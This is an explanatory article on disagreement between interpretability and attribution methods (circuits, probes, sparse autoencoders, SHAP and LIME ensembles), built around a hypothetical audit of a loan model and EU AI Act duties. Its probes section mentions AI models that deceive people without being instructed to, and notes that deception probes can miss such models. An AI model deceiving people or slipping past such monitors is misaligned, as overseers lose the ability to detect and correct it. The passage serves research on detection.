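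*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that exhaustively searched the possible explanations of small networks trained on logical functions. The study found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple interpretations of each circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched the network's internal workings. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

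If the disagreement comes from noise, using more prompts reduces it. If it comes from two redundant units, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions. Switching off either unit alone would change nothing, but switching off both would change the output, showing that they are substitutes. The auditor could then report that the network uses postcode through either of two routes, each captured by one of the single-unit circuits.

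### The case that the differences don't matter

Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. They gave five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) sequences of unrelated words that began to repeat, and each model had to supply the next word of the repetition. They built separate datasets from words of different frequency, plus one that mixed frequencies, and searched for a circuit three times for each model and dataset, producing 75 circuits.

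When Makou and colleagues repeated their search with words of the same frequency, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.39 in the largest model, so the differences they found between circuits for rare and common words don't by themselves show that the models handle them separately. They then added connections that appeared for only one kind of word to a core that appeared for all of them. The added connections improved accuracy on the other kinds of word 81% to 97% as much as on their own kind. A larger core, made of connections shared by most of the datasets, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in all but the smallest model.

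To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found separate circuits with separate functions in six of these models. But the circuits for word frequency weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with common words scored 72% on rare words, while those found with rare words scored 92% on common ones. They attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger.

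Mahale argues that the circuits don't behave alike, so the 73.2% flip rate shows more than which of several equivalent circuits each search happened to return. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, about as often as two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would be. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond that level on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.015.

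This reply is weaker than it looks. The smallest circuits got about 51% of prompts right, which is close to guessing if the score compares the two names in the sentence, as is usual for this task. We can't infer a mechanism from guesses. The largest circuits got about 95% right, so their kappa depends on whether their few errors fell on the same prompts, but two circuits could share a mechanism and still fail on different prompts.

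The two studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues fixed the tool's settings for each model, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale varied the settings and included circuits that barely worked. Both could be right, but neither tested whether circuits that work well but come from different settings can replace one another, which matters most to an auditor.

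Until someone tests that, an auditor should match the evidence to the claim. The circuits need to overlap to support a claim about which components carry the postcode, but they only need to respond in the same way to a changed postcode to support a claim that the network uses postcode at all.

Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. They also warn against a common way of scoring circuits, which keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains any of them. This method inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a lender could use it to make a poor circuit look faithful.

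### Two readings of one network

Mahale used a program to turn circuits into claims, but researchers usually do this themselves, and they can interpret the same network differently. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into the single reordering with the same effect. They concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and chooses the answer that best matches the product. Two patterns predicted by this algorithm accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and keeping only those two patterns improved its predictions.

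Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and came to "completely different conclusions". In their account, each neuron sorts the reorderings into sets, such as all those that put object 5 first, and signals when the answer is not in a particular set. Together, enough of these signals identify the answer. The team tested this account by intervening on the network, and the results seemed to support it. Lan and colleagues point out that both papers had passed peer review.

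In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but neither explained how the neurons work together. The matrices in the first account shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors. Each vector stays in place under some reorderings and moves under others, and this produces the sets in the second account.

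Wu and colleagues also devised a demanding test, based on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. They trained 100 networks and wrote programs to calculate such guarantees. The program based on sets guaranteed 0% for every network. The program based on the combined account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try all 14,400 pairs of reorderings. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which departed from the combined account in ways the researchers could identify.

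A failed guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, because the program may rely on overly pessimistic assumptions. The earlier interventions weren't decisive either. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not have worked as Stander and colleagues described, and the effects were in the same direction.

Trying more settings would not have resolved this dispute, because the two teams agreed on most of what they could measure. Testing whether each explanation could predict more of the network's behaviour did help. A loan auditor can use the same test. If the lender says its network groups applicants by region and then compares their incomes, someone who knows only that explanation and the groupings should be able to predict the decisions on new applications.

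### Probes

An analyst who trains a probe chooses the layer to read, the token (a word or part of a word) whose activations to use, the kind of classifier and the training data.

The training data can change what the probe detects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as underspecification, because many classifiers can fit the same examples equally well. Suppose a researcher wants a probe to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true, and trains it on sentences like the first two in this table.

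| Statement | True? | Right country for the city? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

A probe for truth and a probe for matching cities with countries would both get every training sentence right but disagree on every negated one. High accuracy on more sentences without negation would not show which probe the researcher had, but training data that included negated sentences would.

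Probes for deception can fail in the same way. If every lie in the training data comes from a model that researchers told to lie, the probe may learn to detect the instruction. It could then miss a model that deceives people without being told to. Two teams that train on different collections of lies could each report an accurate probe, yet the two probes could disagree about a new conversation. Each team should test its probe on the other's data, and on honest answers that follow similar instructions.

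Probes at different layers can give different results without conflicting. Suppose an auditor trains five postcode probes at layer 3 and five at layer 9, each on a different sample of applications. All five at layer 3 fail to recover the postcode, and all five at layer 9 succeed. Pooling the ten results gives a flip rate of 56%, even though probes at the same layer always give the same result. The network may not have combined the relevant inputs by layer 3.

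Mahale's method of holding one choice fixed solves this. The auditor compares only probes from the same layer, which gives a flip rate of zero, and reports a separate answer for each layer. The auditor should do the same for any choice that is part of the question, such as the definition of deception. The flip rate should cover choices that should make no difference, such as the random seed or the sample of applications. The auditor should sort the choices into these two groups in the audit plan.

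### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are underspecified too. Each one starts training from random weights, and two with different seeds can learn different features that reconstruct the network's activations about equally well. One might have a single feature for coastal postcodes, while another has separate features for the north and south coasts. Neither is wrong, but an analyst looking for a single coastal feature will find it only in the first.

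Matching features between autoencoders by the similarity of their directions measures how much the two lists overlap, but not whether the difference affects the auditor's answer. To check that, the auditor can run the same test on each autoencoder. They might train five with different seeds and, in each, use pilot data to select the ten features that best distinguish one district from another. They then count how many refusals become approvals when those features are switched off, and compare that with the number when ten random features are switched off.

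Using ten features also guards against a problem that Lan and colleagues list: a feature that seems to represent a concept can fail to activate for some instances of it. An auditor who switched off only the best postcode feature might leave much of the network's postcode information in place.

Suppose four of the five autoencoders indicate that the network relies on postcode and one does not. The modal share is 80%, which just meets Mahale's most lenient threshold, yet two auditors who each used a different one of the five would disagree 40% of the time. Five seeds are also too few to establish the modal share, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of all seeds that would support the claim runs from 38% to 96%. The auditor would need to train many more autoencoders before filing the claim.

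## Combining several methods into one answer

An auditor who has run several methods on version 4.2 could merge their results instead of choosing one. Merging removes the temptation to pick a favourite, but it can produce a claim that none of the methods supports. The auditor also has to choose how to merge the results.

### The rules and their assumptions

Suppose method A attributes a refusal to income, debt and postcode in shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and method B in shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In the table, M is the number of methods, aᵢⱼ is the share that method i assigns to feature j, rᵢⱼ is that feature's rank under method i, and k is 2.

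| Rule | Formula | Assumption | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the attributions | (1/M) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ | All methods estimate the same numbers equally well | (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) |
| Average the ranks | (1/M) Σᵢ rᵢⱼ | Only the order matters, and every step in rank counts the same | All three tie |
| Vote on the top k | Keep j if more than M/2 methods have rᵢⱼ ≤ k | Methods are usually right and make separate mistakes | Debt |
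| Weight by a score | Σᵢ wᵢaᵢⱼ, with weights that add up to 1 | The score that sets the weights tracks correctness | (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) with 70% on A |
| Keep the intersection | Keep j if every method has rᵢⱼ ≤ k | Naming a wrong feature is worse than missing a right one | Debt |
| Abstain | Answer only if agreement is at least τ | Methods disagree when they are wrong | No answer |

Method A gave income six times the credit of postcode, and method B gave postcode six times the credit of income. Averaging them makes income, postcode and debt seem about equally important, which neither method found. The intersection contains only debt, which ranks last in the average.

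*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) describes two alternatives to the mean. The first takes each feature's median score across the methods, which equals the mean when there are only two methods. The second, the Kemeny–Young rule, compares each possible ranking with every method's ranking and picks the one with the fewest pairs of features in the opposite order, though for A and B all six rankings tie.

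Averaging signed scores causes another problem. Bhatt and colleagues average (−1, 0) with (0, 1) and get (−0.5, 0.5), so two explanations that each give weight to only one feature become one that gives both features weights of equal size. If one method gives postcode a score of +0.3 and another gives it −0.3, the average is zero, and postcode seems not to matter.

### What averaging guarantees

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, gave the standard argument for averaging. They assume that a true explanation T exists and that each method's explanation Eᵢ estimates it. If Ē is the average explanation, then

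(1/M) Σᵢ ‖Eᵢ − T‖² = ‖Ē − T‖² + (1/M) Σᵢ ‖Eᵢ − Ē‖².

The left side is the average squared error of the individual methods. The last term measures how far the methods differ and cannot be negative, so the squared error of the averaged answer is never larger than the left side. Suppose postcode's true share is 0.6 and two methods give 0.6 and 0.2. Their squared errors are 0 and 0.16, which average 0.08. The averaged share is 0.4, with a squared error of 0.04. This is half the average squared error of the two methods, but still larger than the first method's error of 0.

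The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because the equation holds for any T. The average is at least as close to any explanation, true or false, as the typical method is.

Rieger and Hansen tested averages of five methods on five image networks. They removed parts of each image in order of importance and scored how quickly the network's output fell. On ResNet101 the average scored 81.1, compared with 77.8 for the best single method. On ResNet50 the average tied with guided backpropagation at 80.9. On small images of handwritten digits, averaging was about as good as the best single method.

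The weights were equal, so they did not depend on this score, but the score isn't ground truth. LIME did no better than an edge detector that doesn't use the network, so the score may partly reward outlining the object. Guided backpropagation, which tied for the best score on ResNet50, is one of the methods that failed the random-weights check.

A later study found the opposite for plain averaging. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods on 500 images with two measures of faithfulness. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, beat the plain average on both measures in all five networks. The two studies used different methods and scores, so an auditor cannot assume that an average will beat the best method in it.

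### Choosing the weights by a score

Decker and colleagues proposed setting the weights by optimisation. For each image, they altered the input in 50 random ways and found the weights that minimised infidelity, the error in predicting how the output changes. On 200 new alterations, the combined explanation's infidelity was 7% to 13% lower than that of the best single method.

Much of this gain was close to guaranteed, because the optimised combination can always put all its weight on one method and so can't do worse than that method on the 50 alterations. The weights also change from image to image, often across the whole range from 0 to 1, while each single method in the comparison stayed the same for every image.

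A different test gave a less favourable result. The researchers removed each explanation's most important pixels from images and measured how far ResNet18's confidence fell, averaged over nine amounts of removal. Explanations score better on this test when confidence falls further.

| Explanation | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Weights optimised for stability | 10.37 |
| VarGrad (a gradient method) alone | 9.84 |
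| Guided backpropagation alone | 9.77 |
| Plain average | 9.57 |
| Weights optimised for infidelity | 9.50 |

The combination optimised for one kind of faithfulness therefore came last of these five on another kind. The combination optimised for stability did best, but stability is a risky target. Guided backpropagation was the most stable single method on three of the four networks where the researchers tested it, and the output of a method that mostly traces edges should change little when the input changes slightly.

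Bhatt and colleagues had already reported more stable explanations after replacing a person's Shapley values with a weighted average of those of similar people. On an income dataset, this reduced the average difference between neighbouring explanations from 0.16 to 0.07, though giving everyone the same explanation would reduce it to zero. They measured gains only in stability and simplicity, and described faithfulness as "even harder to aggregate". In the loan audit, this method would explain a refusal partly by what mattered for other applicants.

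Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combined LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which explains a prediction by a rule that almost guarantees it. They scored each explanation on simplicity, stability and faithfulness. One of their weighting schemes, TOPSIS, then gives method i the weight

Cᵢ = Sᵢ⁻ / (Sᵢ⁺ + Sᵢ⁻),

where Sᵢ⁺ and Sᵢ⁻ are its distances from the best and worst scores that any of the methods achieved. They tested the combinations on five datasets, three of them about credit, with at most ten predictions from each.

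The combination was judged by the same three scores that had set its weights. On the credit datasets, it was not significantly more faithful than any of the methods it combined, and SHAP was always the most stable. The combination did best on simplicity, but this score depends only on which ranks appear in the explanation, so all rankings without ties get the same score. The measured gains therefore reflect how many tied features each explanation has.

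### Choosing the weights by agreement

Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, trust a method more if it agrees with the others. Their combined rank for feature j is

Σᵢ cᵢrᵢⱼ / Σᵢ cᵢ,

where cᵢ is method i's average agreement with the other methods. Agreement can mean a shared top k, or that two methods treat the same past cases as similar to the one being explained.

They tested AGREE on eight datasets with a simple predictor that looks up the five most similar past cases, using the combined importances to weight each feature when measuring similarity. For explanations of single predictions, AGREE matched or beat a plain average of ranks on seven of the eight datasets. For explanations of whole models, it brought no significant improvement.

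This test rewards features that help predict the outcome, whether or not the model being explained uses them. If postcode predicted loan default but the lender's model didn't use it, an explanation that wrongly included postcode could score well.

Weighting by agreement also favours whichever family has the most members. Suppose four gradient methods agree perfectly with one another, two perturbation methods agree perfectly with each other, and agreement between the families is 0.2. Each gradient method gets a confidence of 0.68 and each perturbation method gets 0.36. The gradient family's share of the total weight rises from 67% to 79%, although there is no evidence that it is more accurate.

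### One family with four votes

A plain vote has a similar problem. Suppose Vanilla Gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients all leave postcode out of the top three, while LIME and KernelSHAP include it.

| Way of counting | Leave postcode out | Include postcode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per method | 4 | 2 | Leave it out |
| One vote per family | 1 | 1 | No majority |

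Assume, as before, that a method leaves postcode out 20% of the time when the model uses it and 90% of the time when it does not. Suppose a reader starts from even odds, then sees four methods leave postcode out and two include it. If all six methods are independent, the reader should be 86.5% confident that the model doesn't use postcode. If the members of each family always err together, there are only two independent results, one on each side, and the reader should be only 36% confident.

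An auditor also has to choose how to group methods into families. On a linear model, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients return the same attributions as LIME and KernelSHAP, so they could reasonably be grouped together. The four methods in that family would then split two against two. Pilot data are a better basis for grouping because they show which methods get the same planted models wrong.

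### When combining is legitimate

Combining makes sense when the methods estimate the same quantity and their errors are partly independent. Two programs that estimate marginal Shapley values from random samples, with the same reference applicants, meet both conditions. If each of M estimates has an error variance of σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average has a variance of

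σ²[1 + (M − 1)ρ]/M.

Averaging six independent estimates would reduce the variance by 83%. If the estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces it by only 42%, about as much as averaging 1.7 independent estimates would. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias the estimates share.

Decker and colleagues found some benefit from combining gradient and perturbation methods. Optimised combinations had an infidelity of 2.76 with all six methods, compared with 2.82 with the three gradient methods and 2.92 with the three perturbation methods. They acknowledge that a weakness common to all the methods could still compromise the result.

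Averaging explanations does not reduce error when the methods answer different questions. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a single prediction can have more than one correct attribution. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a low income or a bad postcode, and an applicant has both. Shapley values give each feature half the credit, while a method that looks for the smallest sufficient reason could give all the credit to income. Both attributions are correct, but their average, ¾ for income and ¼ for postcode, answers neither question.

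Such an average can depend on the units of the inputs. In the earlier model, 3 × debt + 2 × postcode risk, the gradients for debt and postcode are (3, 2) and the contributions against a zero baseline are (3, 6). If the auditor converts each pair to shares and averages them, postcode ranks first with 53%. If the lender records postcode risk in units a tenth the size, every prediction stays the same, but postcode's share falls to 36% and debt ranks first.

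*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reached a similar conclusion from its own loan data. Its system averaged SHAP and LIME scores, then passed the top four features to a language model. The two methods ordered the features so differently that the paper calls the averaged ranking "not the consensus of anything" and recommends combining only the sets of top features, by intersection or union.

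Elangovan and Ting oppose any merging of conflicting results, because a composite score does not show which conclusion to base a decision on. They want researchers to report results from at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. In their X-ray study, averaging the two methods' stability scores would give InceptionV3 0.71 and DenseNet201 0.69, which would hide that the methods rank the two models in opposite order.

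### How the rule changes the errors

The rule for combining methods also determines which mistakes the auditor makes. The table assumes three independent methods, each of which misses a real use of postcode 20% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time.

| Flag postcode if | Missed uses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any method flags it | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| At least two methods flag it | 10.4% | 2.8% |
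| All three flag it | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Reporting only the intersection would miss almost half of the real uses of postcode. The intersection suits a developer who wants a short list of features that surely matter, but when a regulator is looking for discrimination, the missed cases favour the lender.

Abstaining when methods disagree reduces both kinds of error but leaves some cases unanswered. With two of these methods, the auditor would abstain on 32% of refusals where postcode mattered and 18% of those where it did not. Among the refusals that got an answer, the error rates would fall to about 6% and 1%. However, if the two methods shared every error, they would never disagree, and the error rates would not fall.

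The auditor should not treat an abstention as a finding that postcode didn't matter. If postcode mattered in half of 200 refusals, the auditor would abstain on 50 of the 200, and postcode would have mattered in 32 of those 50. All five studies of combined explanations above produced an answer for every prediction, so they provide no evidence about how well abstention works in practice.

### Weights and members as new choices

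Six methods can form 57 different ensembles of two or more, before anyone chooses weights. Chatterjee and colleagues considered 24 combinations of eight weighting schemes and three voting rules, and kept those that did best. Rieger and Hansen also tried a version that divides each feature's average by the methods' standard deviation plus a constant, which gives less credit to features on which the methods disagree. They picked the constant after trying several values. These are ordinary steps in developing a method, but a lender could use the same freedom to hide the influence of postcode.

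When the lender averages A and B, any weight above 60% on A ranks postcode last. The lender could also rank postcode last with equal weights by adding a near-copy of A, which changes the average to (0.43, 0.30, 0.27). It could defend the addition by saying that it makes the ensemble larger and more robust.

Even the scaling can change which feature ranks first. Rieger and Hansen scale each explanation to add up to 1, while Decker and colleagues divide it by its largest value. Suppose one method gives income, postcode and debt scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.25, 0.4 and 0.35. Income has a higher average than postcode under Rieger and Hansen's scaling (0.425 to 0.4), but postcode is higher under Decker and colleagues' (0.83 to 0.81). The written plan therefore has to specify which explanations to combine, how to group, scale and weight them, and the rule for combining them.

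An ensemble offers some protection against manipulated inputs. Rieger and Hansen altered 100 images to make their explanations resemble those of other images. The overlap in the most important pixels rose by 0.24 when the explanation averaged three methods, compared with 0.40 to 0.49 when it came from a single method. But their attacker could not change the network. They note that in earlier work, attackers who could change a network's weights fooled every method tested. A lender could also change the weights, because it controls its own model.

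### Choosing a primary method, an ensemble or abstention

The auditor can make the choice in this order:

1. If one method answers the audit question directly, make it the primary method and print the other results beside it.
2. If no method does, use an ensemble, provided that all its members estimate the same quantity, the pilot shows that they make different mistakes, and the fixed combination beats its best member on fresh pilot models. Give each group of related methods one vote, and abstain when the groups split.
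3. If an ensemble fails any of these conditions, abstain from a combined answer and report each method's result separately.

Substitution directly tests whether postcode decided a refusal, so it stays the primary method for version 4.2, as planned. Taking a majority vote among substitution, Shapley values and LIME would make the audit worse. In the earlier example, postcode decided 32 of 400 refusals according to substitution, but it had one of the three largest Shapley values in only nine of those. If LIME flagged the same nine and neither method flagged anyone else, a majority vote would reduce the count from 32 to nine. The verdict would change from "shown" to "below 5%", even though the auditor had seen the other 23 refusals turn into approvals when only the postcode and the fields derived from it changed.

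An ensemble is worth considering if the lender won't let the auditor rerun the deployed model and releases only attributions. The auditor could average two sets of Shapley values that share a reference group, after checking on planted models that the average works better than either set. If the best single method misses four of 20 planted models and the ensemble misses two, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the auditor should keep the single method unless a larger pilot shows that the ensemble is better.

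Suppose the auditor instead has two groups of methods that both pass the pilot and estimate the same quantity. The groups agree that postcode mattered in 15 of 400 refusals, agree that it didn't in 345, and disagree on the other 40. If the auditor drops those 40, the rate is 4.2%, just below the 5% in the audit claim. But postcode could have mattered in none of the 40 or all of them, so even if every agreed answer is right, the rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 3.8% to 13.8%. That range includes 5%, so the verdict has to be "not resolved".

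## Reporting disagreement to decision-makers and regulators

The regulator, the lender and the refused applicant see the auditor's report but not the runs behind it. To judge whether the auditor picked a convenient explanation, they need the report to include several details that auditors can easily leave out.

| The report includes | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Every method the auditor ran, including runs that crashed | An explanation picked from 18 runs is much weaker evidence than the same explanation from a single planned run. |
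| Results that went the other way, next to those that support the claim | Many readers never reach an appendix. |
| Settings, including the reference group and the grouping of features | A Shapley value of zero for postcode may only mean that the reference applicants live in similar postcodes. |
| The spread of results | The features in third and fourth place may be almost tied. |
| The result on null models | A method that often flags postcode in models that ignore it provides little evidence. |
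| Deviations from the plan, and whether anyone had seen results first | A sensible change may also have been a convenient one. |
| How the auditor chose any example applicants | The clearest example out of 400 is rarely typical. |

The claim must also be no stronger than the results support. Counting the methods on each side is a poor way to judge how strong it can be, as the earlier majority-vote example showed.

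| Result | Strongest justified wording |
|---|---|
| Rerunning the model shows that many other postcodes would have led to approval | "Postcode decided this refusal", even if an attribution method ranks postcode low |
| Every attribution method ranks postcode highly, but the auditor could not rerun the model | "All the attribution methods rank postcode among the main factors" |
| Attribution methods from different families disagree, and the auditor could not rerun the model | "The methods disagree about postcode", followed by each result |
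| The confidence interval includes the threshold in the claim | "Not resolved" |

A regulator could also set a minimum modal share, as Mahale proposes, and refuse claims that too few settings support.

### A model report

Suppose the auditor reports on one refusal, and postcode is a main factor according to two methods but not the third. The settings in this example come from the registered plan, and the results are invented.

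| Part | Text of the report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Postcode decided the refusal of application 217. Version 4.2 of the model would have approved it with 64 of the other 199 postcodes. The plan set the minimum at 20. |
| Methods | Substitution (primary), LIME and marginal Shapley values. The auditor ran no others. |
| Results that support the claim | Substitution, as above. LIME gives postcode the second-largest attribution, against the applicant. |
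| Results that do not | Postcode has only the fourth-largest Shapley value, 0.058. Job history is third with 0.061. Each has a standard error of 0.002, so their order is uncertain. |
| Settings | Shapley: 1,000 approved applicants as the reference and 2,000 random feature orders. LIME: 5,000 altered copies and default settings. Both treat postcode and the fields derived from it as one feature. |
| Null models | The auditor also tested 99 copies trained on randomly reassigned postcodes. Postcode decided this application in one copy. It reached the top three in 12 copies with LIME and in four with Shapley values. |
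| Choice of example | The auditor drew application 217 at random from the 400 refusals in the audit. Postcode decided 32 of the 400 (8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.7% to 11.1%). |
| Deviations | The plan required null copies only for substitution. The auditor added the LIME and Shapley runs after seeing the other results. They do not affect the claim. |
| Limits | These results do not show whether the next version of the model will depend on postcode. |

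The claim is firm because substitution tests it directly, and it would be just as firm if LIME had also left postcode out. If substitution had disagreed, the report would have to state that postcode did not decide the refusal, even though two attribution methods ranked it highly. The null results are also a reason not to rely much on LIME, which put postcode in the top three for 12 copies that could not have learned anything useful from it.

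The lender could publish a much shorter account of the same audit:

> We analysed this refusal with SHAP, an established method based on game theory. Postcode was not among the three most important factors.

Both sentences are true. With the even odds and error rates assumed at the start, a reader who sees only this account would be 82% confident that the model does not use postcode. Learning that two other independent methods had identified postcode as a factor should lower that confidence to 7%, even before accounting for one of those methods being a direct test.

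### What the checklists cover

The lender could expand its account to satisfy a detailed checklist and still mislead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes one such checklist, with ten items that every study using attributions should report, and illustrates it with a credit-risk model.

| Item | Entry in the credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Boosted decision trees, predicting one applicant's probability of default |
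| 2. Features and how the report displays them | 14 columns of data |
| 3. Baseline | 1,000 records from the training data |
| 4. Value function | Marginal |
| 5. Path or sampling strategy | TreeSHAP's exact calculation |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Several, including that the attributions add up to the right total |
| 7. Approximation error and randomness | None, because the calculation is exact |
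| 8. Sanity checks | Passed, since attributions changed almost completely when the model's parameters were randomised |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | An infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the method understates their joint effect |

These entries would let another analyst repeat most of the calculation, and items 3 and 4 would show which question it answered. But no item covers the other methods the researchers tried or whether they chose this one after seeing the results. Elsewhere, the same paper recommends that people working in high-stakes fields report several methods side by side and analyse any disagreement. An eleventh item could add this to the checklist.

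Two entries in the example are also weaker than they look. TreeSHAP is exact for the 1,000 reference records, but a different 1,000 would give slightly different attributions, so the results have some sampling error. The full text of item 9 requires at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, but the example gives only a faithfulness measure, with no comparison for judging whether 0.012 is good.

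Lan and colleagues pair common faults in mechanistic claims, such as those about circuits, with guidelines for auditors. To avoid cherry-picking, researchers should test a random or complete set of cases and report the negative ones. They should also run the method on null models, test the explanation on new and altered inputs, and follow up correlations with interventions. An auditor could apply all four guidelines to the loan model, and the first covers part of what the ten-item list leaves out. But a lender could satisfy that first guideline by reporting one harmless negative case, unless the auditor asked for all of them.

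A worked medical example shows how much detail such an audit needs. Researchers claim to have found the components a model uses to recognise heart attacks in short patient descriptions. The auditor records the exact model, software, random seeds and test data. The auditor then reads the altered descriptions to check that they sound realistic but have a different clinical meaning, and confirms that the alterations lower the model's accuracy. Without that drop, restoring a component's original activation would have no lost accuracy to recover.

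Lan and colleagues want any standard to be one consideration among many, because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They would not trust an auditing system until people had refined it through use. Their position paper includes guidelines as early examples, but in it they mainly argue for an online platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results.

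They also propose recording which assumptions each claim relies on, so that a failed assumption triggers a warning about every claim that depends on it. In the loan audit, if a later test showed that LIME often flags postcode whatever the model does, the regulator could quickly find every earlier report that relied on LIME.

### How readers respond to contrary evidence

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested whether people rely less on a wrong prediction when they also see an argument against it. Participants read 20 hotel reviews and judged which were real and which were written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. A model made a prediction for each review and got eight wrong. The analysis included 178 people, split at random into four groups of about 45.

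| Group | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | The model's prediction |
| Supporting explanation | The prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted |
| Dissenting explanation | The same, plus a second model's opposite prediction and its supporting words |
| Both sides from one model | The prediction, with the words for and against it highlighted |

The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the eight wrong predictions that a participant accepted. Overreliance was significantly lower with a dissenting explanation than with a supporting explanation alone (p < 0.001). It was also lower than when both sides came from one model (p = 0.009), so seeing more highlighted words does not fully explain the effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. A supporting explanation did not increase overreliance compared with the prediction alone,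 although the researchers had expected it to.

Over all 20 reviews, agreement with the model had a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 among people who saw a supporting explanation. Kappa was 0.12 in a later group of 45 people who saw no predictions. It was about as low among people who saw dissenting explanations, so the dissent seems to have cancelled most of the model's influence.

However, the choice of reviews made a loss of accuracy unlikely. The first model was right on about 87% of reviews overall, but Reingold and colleagues used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, and it was right on about 60% of those. People without help were right about 61% of the time, so participants could follow the model or ignore it and score about the same. With a model that is usually right, ignoring it more often could make decisions worse.

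The unchanged accuracy also suggests that people did not get better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. If they rejected more of the eight wrong predictions but still got the same number of reviews right, they must also have rejected more of the 12 correct ones. Because there were only two possible answers, the dissenting second model was right about all eight reviews used to measure overreliance, so the experiment does not show what happens when both models are wrong.

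The loan audit also differs from the experiment because LIME and SHAP explain the same refusal by the same model, whereas the experiment's dissent came from another model's prediction. None of the four groups saw two methods disagree about one prediction. Some participants said they followed whichever side had more highlighting, which is a reason to give conflicting results equal space in a report.

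*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and larger experiment on a related idea, in which 628 people chose suitable exercises for others. Some saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice, and others saw how that choice differed from the one a person would probably make. The contrastive explanations improved people's own skill at the task significantly more, without reducing their accuracy while they had the AI's help. Comparing the AI's choice with a random alternative seemed to help less, though that difference was only marginally significant.

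These results concern learning, so they neither confirm nor contradict the drop in overreliance. But they suggest that a report should address the mistake its readers are likely to make. In the model report, the auditor could add that a feature with only the fourth-largest Shapley value can still determine a refusal.

Neither experiment shows that regulators would make better decisions after reading about conflicting explanations. The stronger argument for disclosure is that without it, readers cannot tell whether an explanation was cherry-picked.

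### What the law requires

The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The company that develops such a system must write technical documentation covering the points in Annex IV, including "the general logic of the AI system" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the company that uses the system must provide the explanation, and the developer must give that company the information it needs to do so. A lender that builds its own model has both duties.

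The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, changing when some duties begin but not the wording of Article 86 or Annex IV. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Annex IV documentation for credit models | Applies from 2 December 2027. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. |
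| Article 86 explanations | The general start date was 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not postpone it. |
| Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 | The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply only if the design changes significantly from that date. |

It is unclear whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 yet. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not apply until December 2027. Article 111's exception for existing systems could also exclude version 4.2 for as long as the lender keeps its design. The article does not specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

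Neither Article 86 nor Annex IV names an explanation method or expressly requires companies to disclose conflicting explanations. Point 2(g) of Annex IV comes closest, covering test logs, all test reports, and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. A regulator could argue that this includes an explanation run that flagged postcode, but the lender could reply that the run was exploratory and not a test. The documentation goes to the authorities, not to the applicant.

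Caraker and colleagues argue that lenders must already disclose one kind of disagreement, SHAP rankings that change when a model is retrained. They interpret this instability as a "known and foreseeable circumstance" that Article 13 requires developers to describe in their instructions. Their interpretation would not cover a conflict between LIME and SHAP on a single model.

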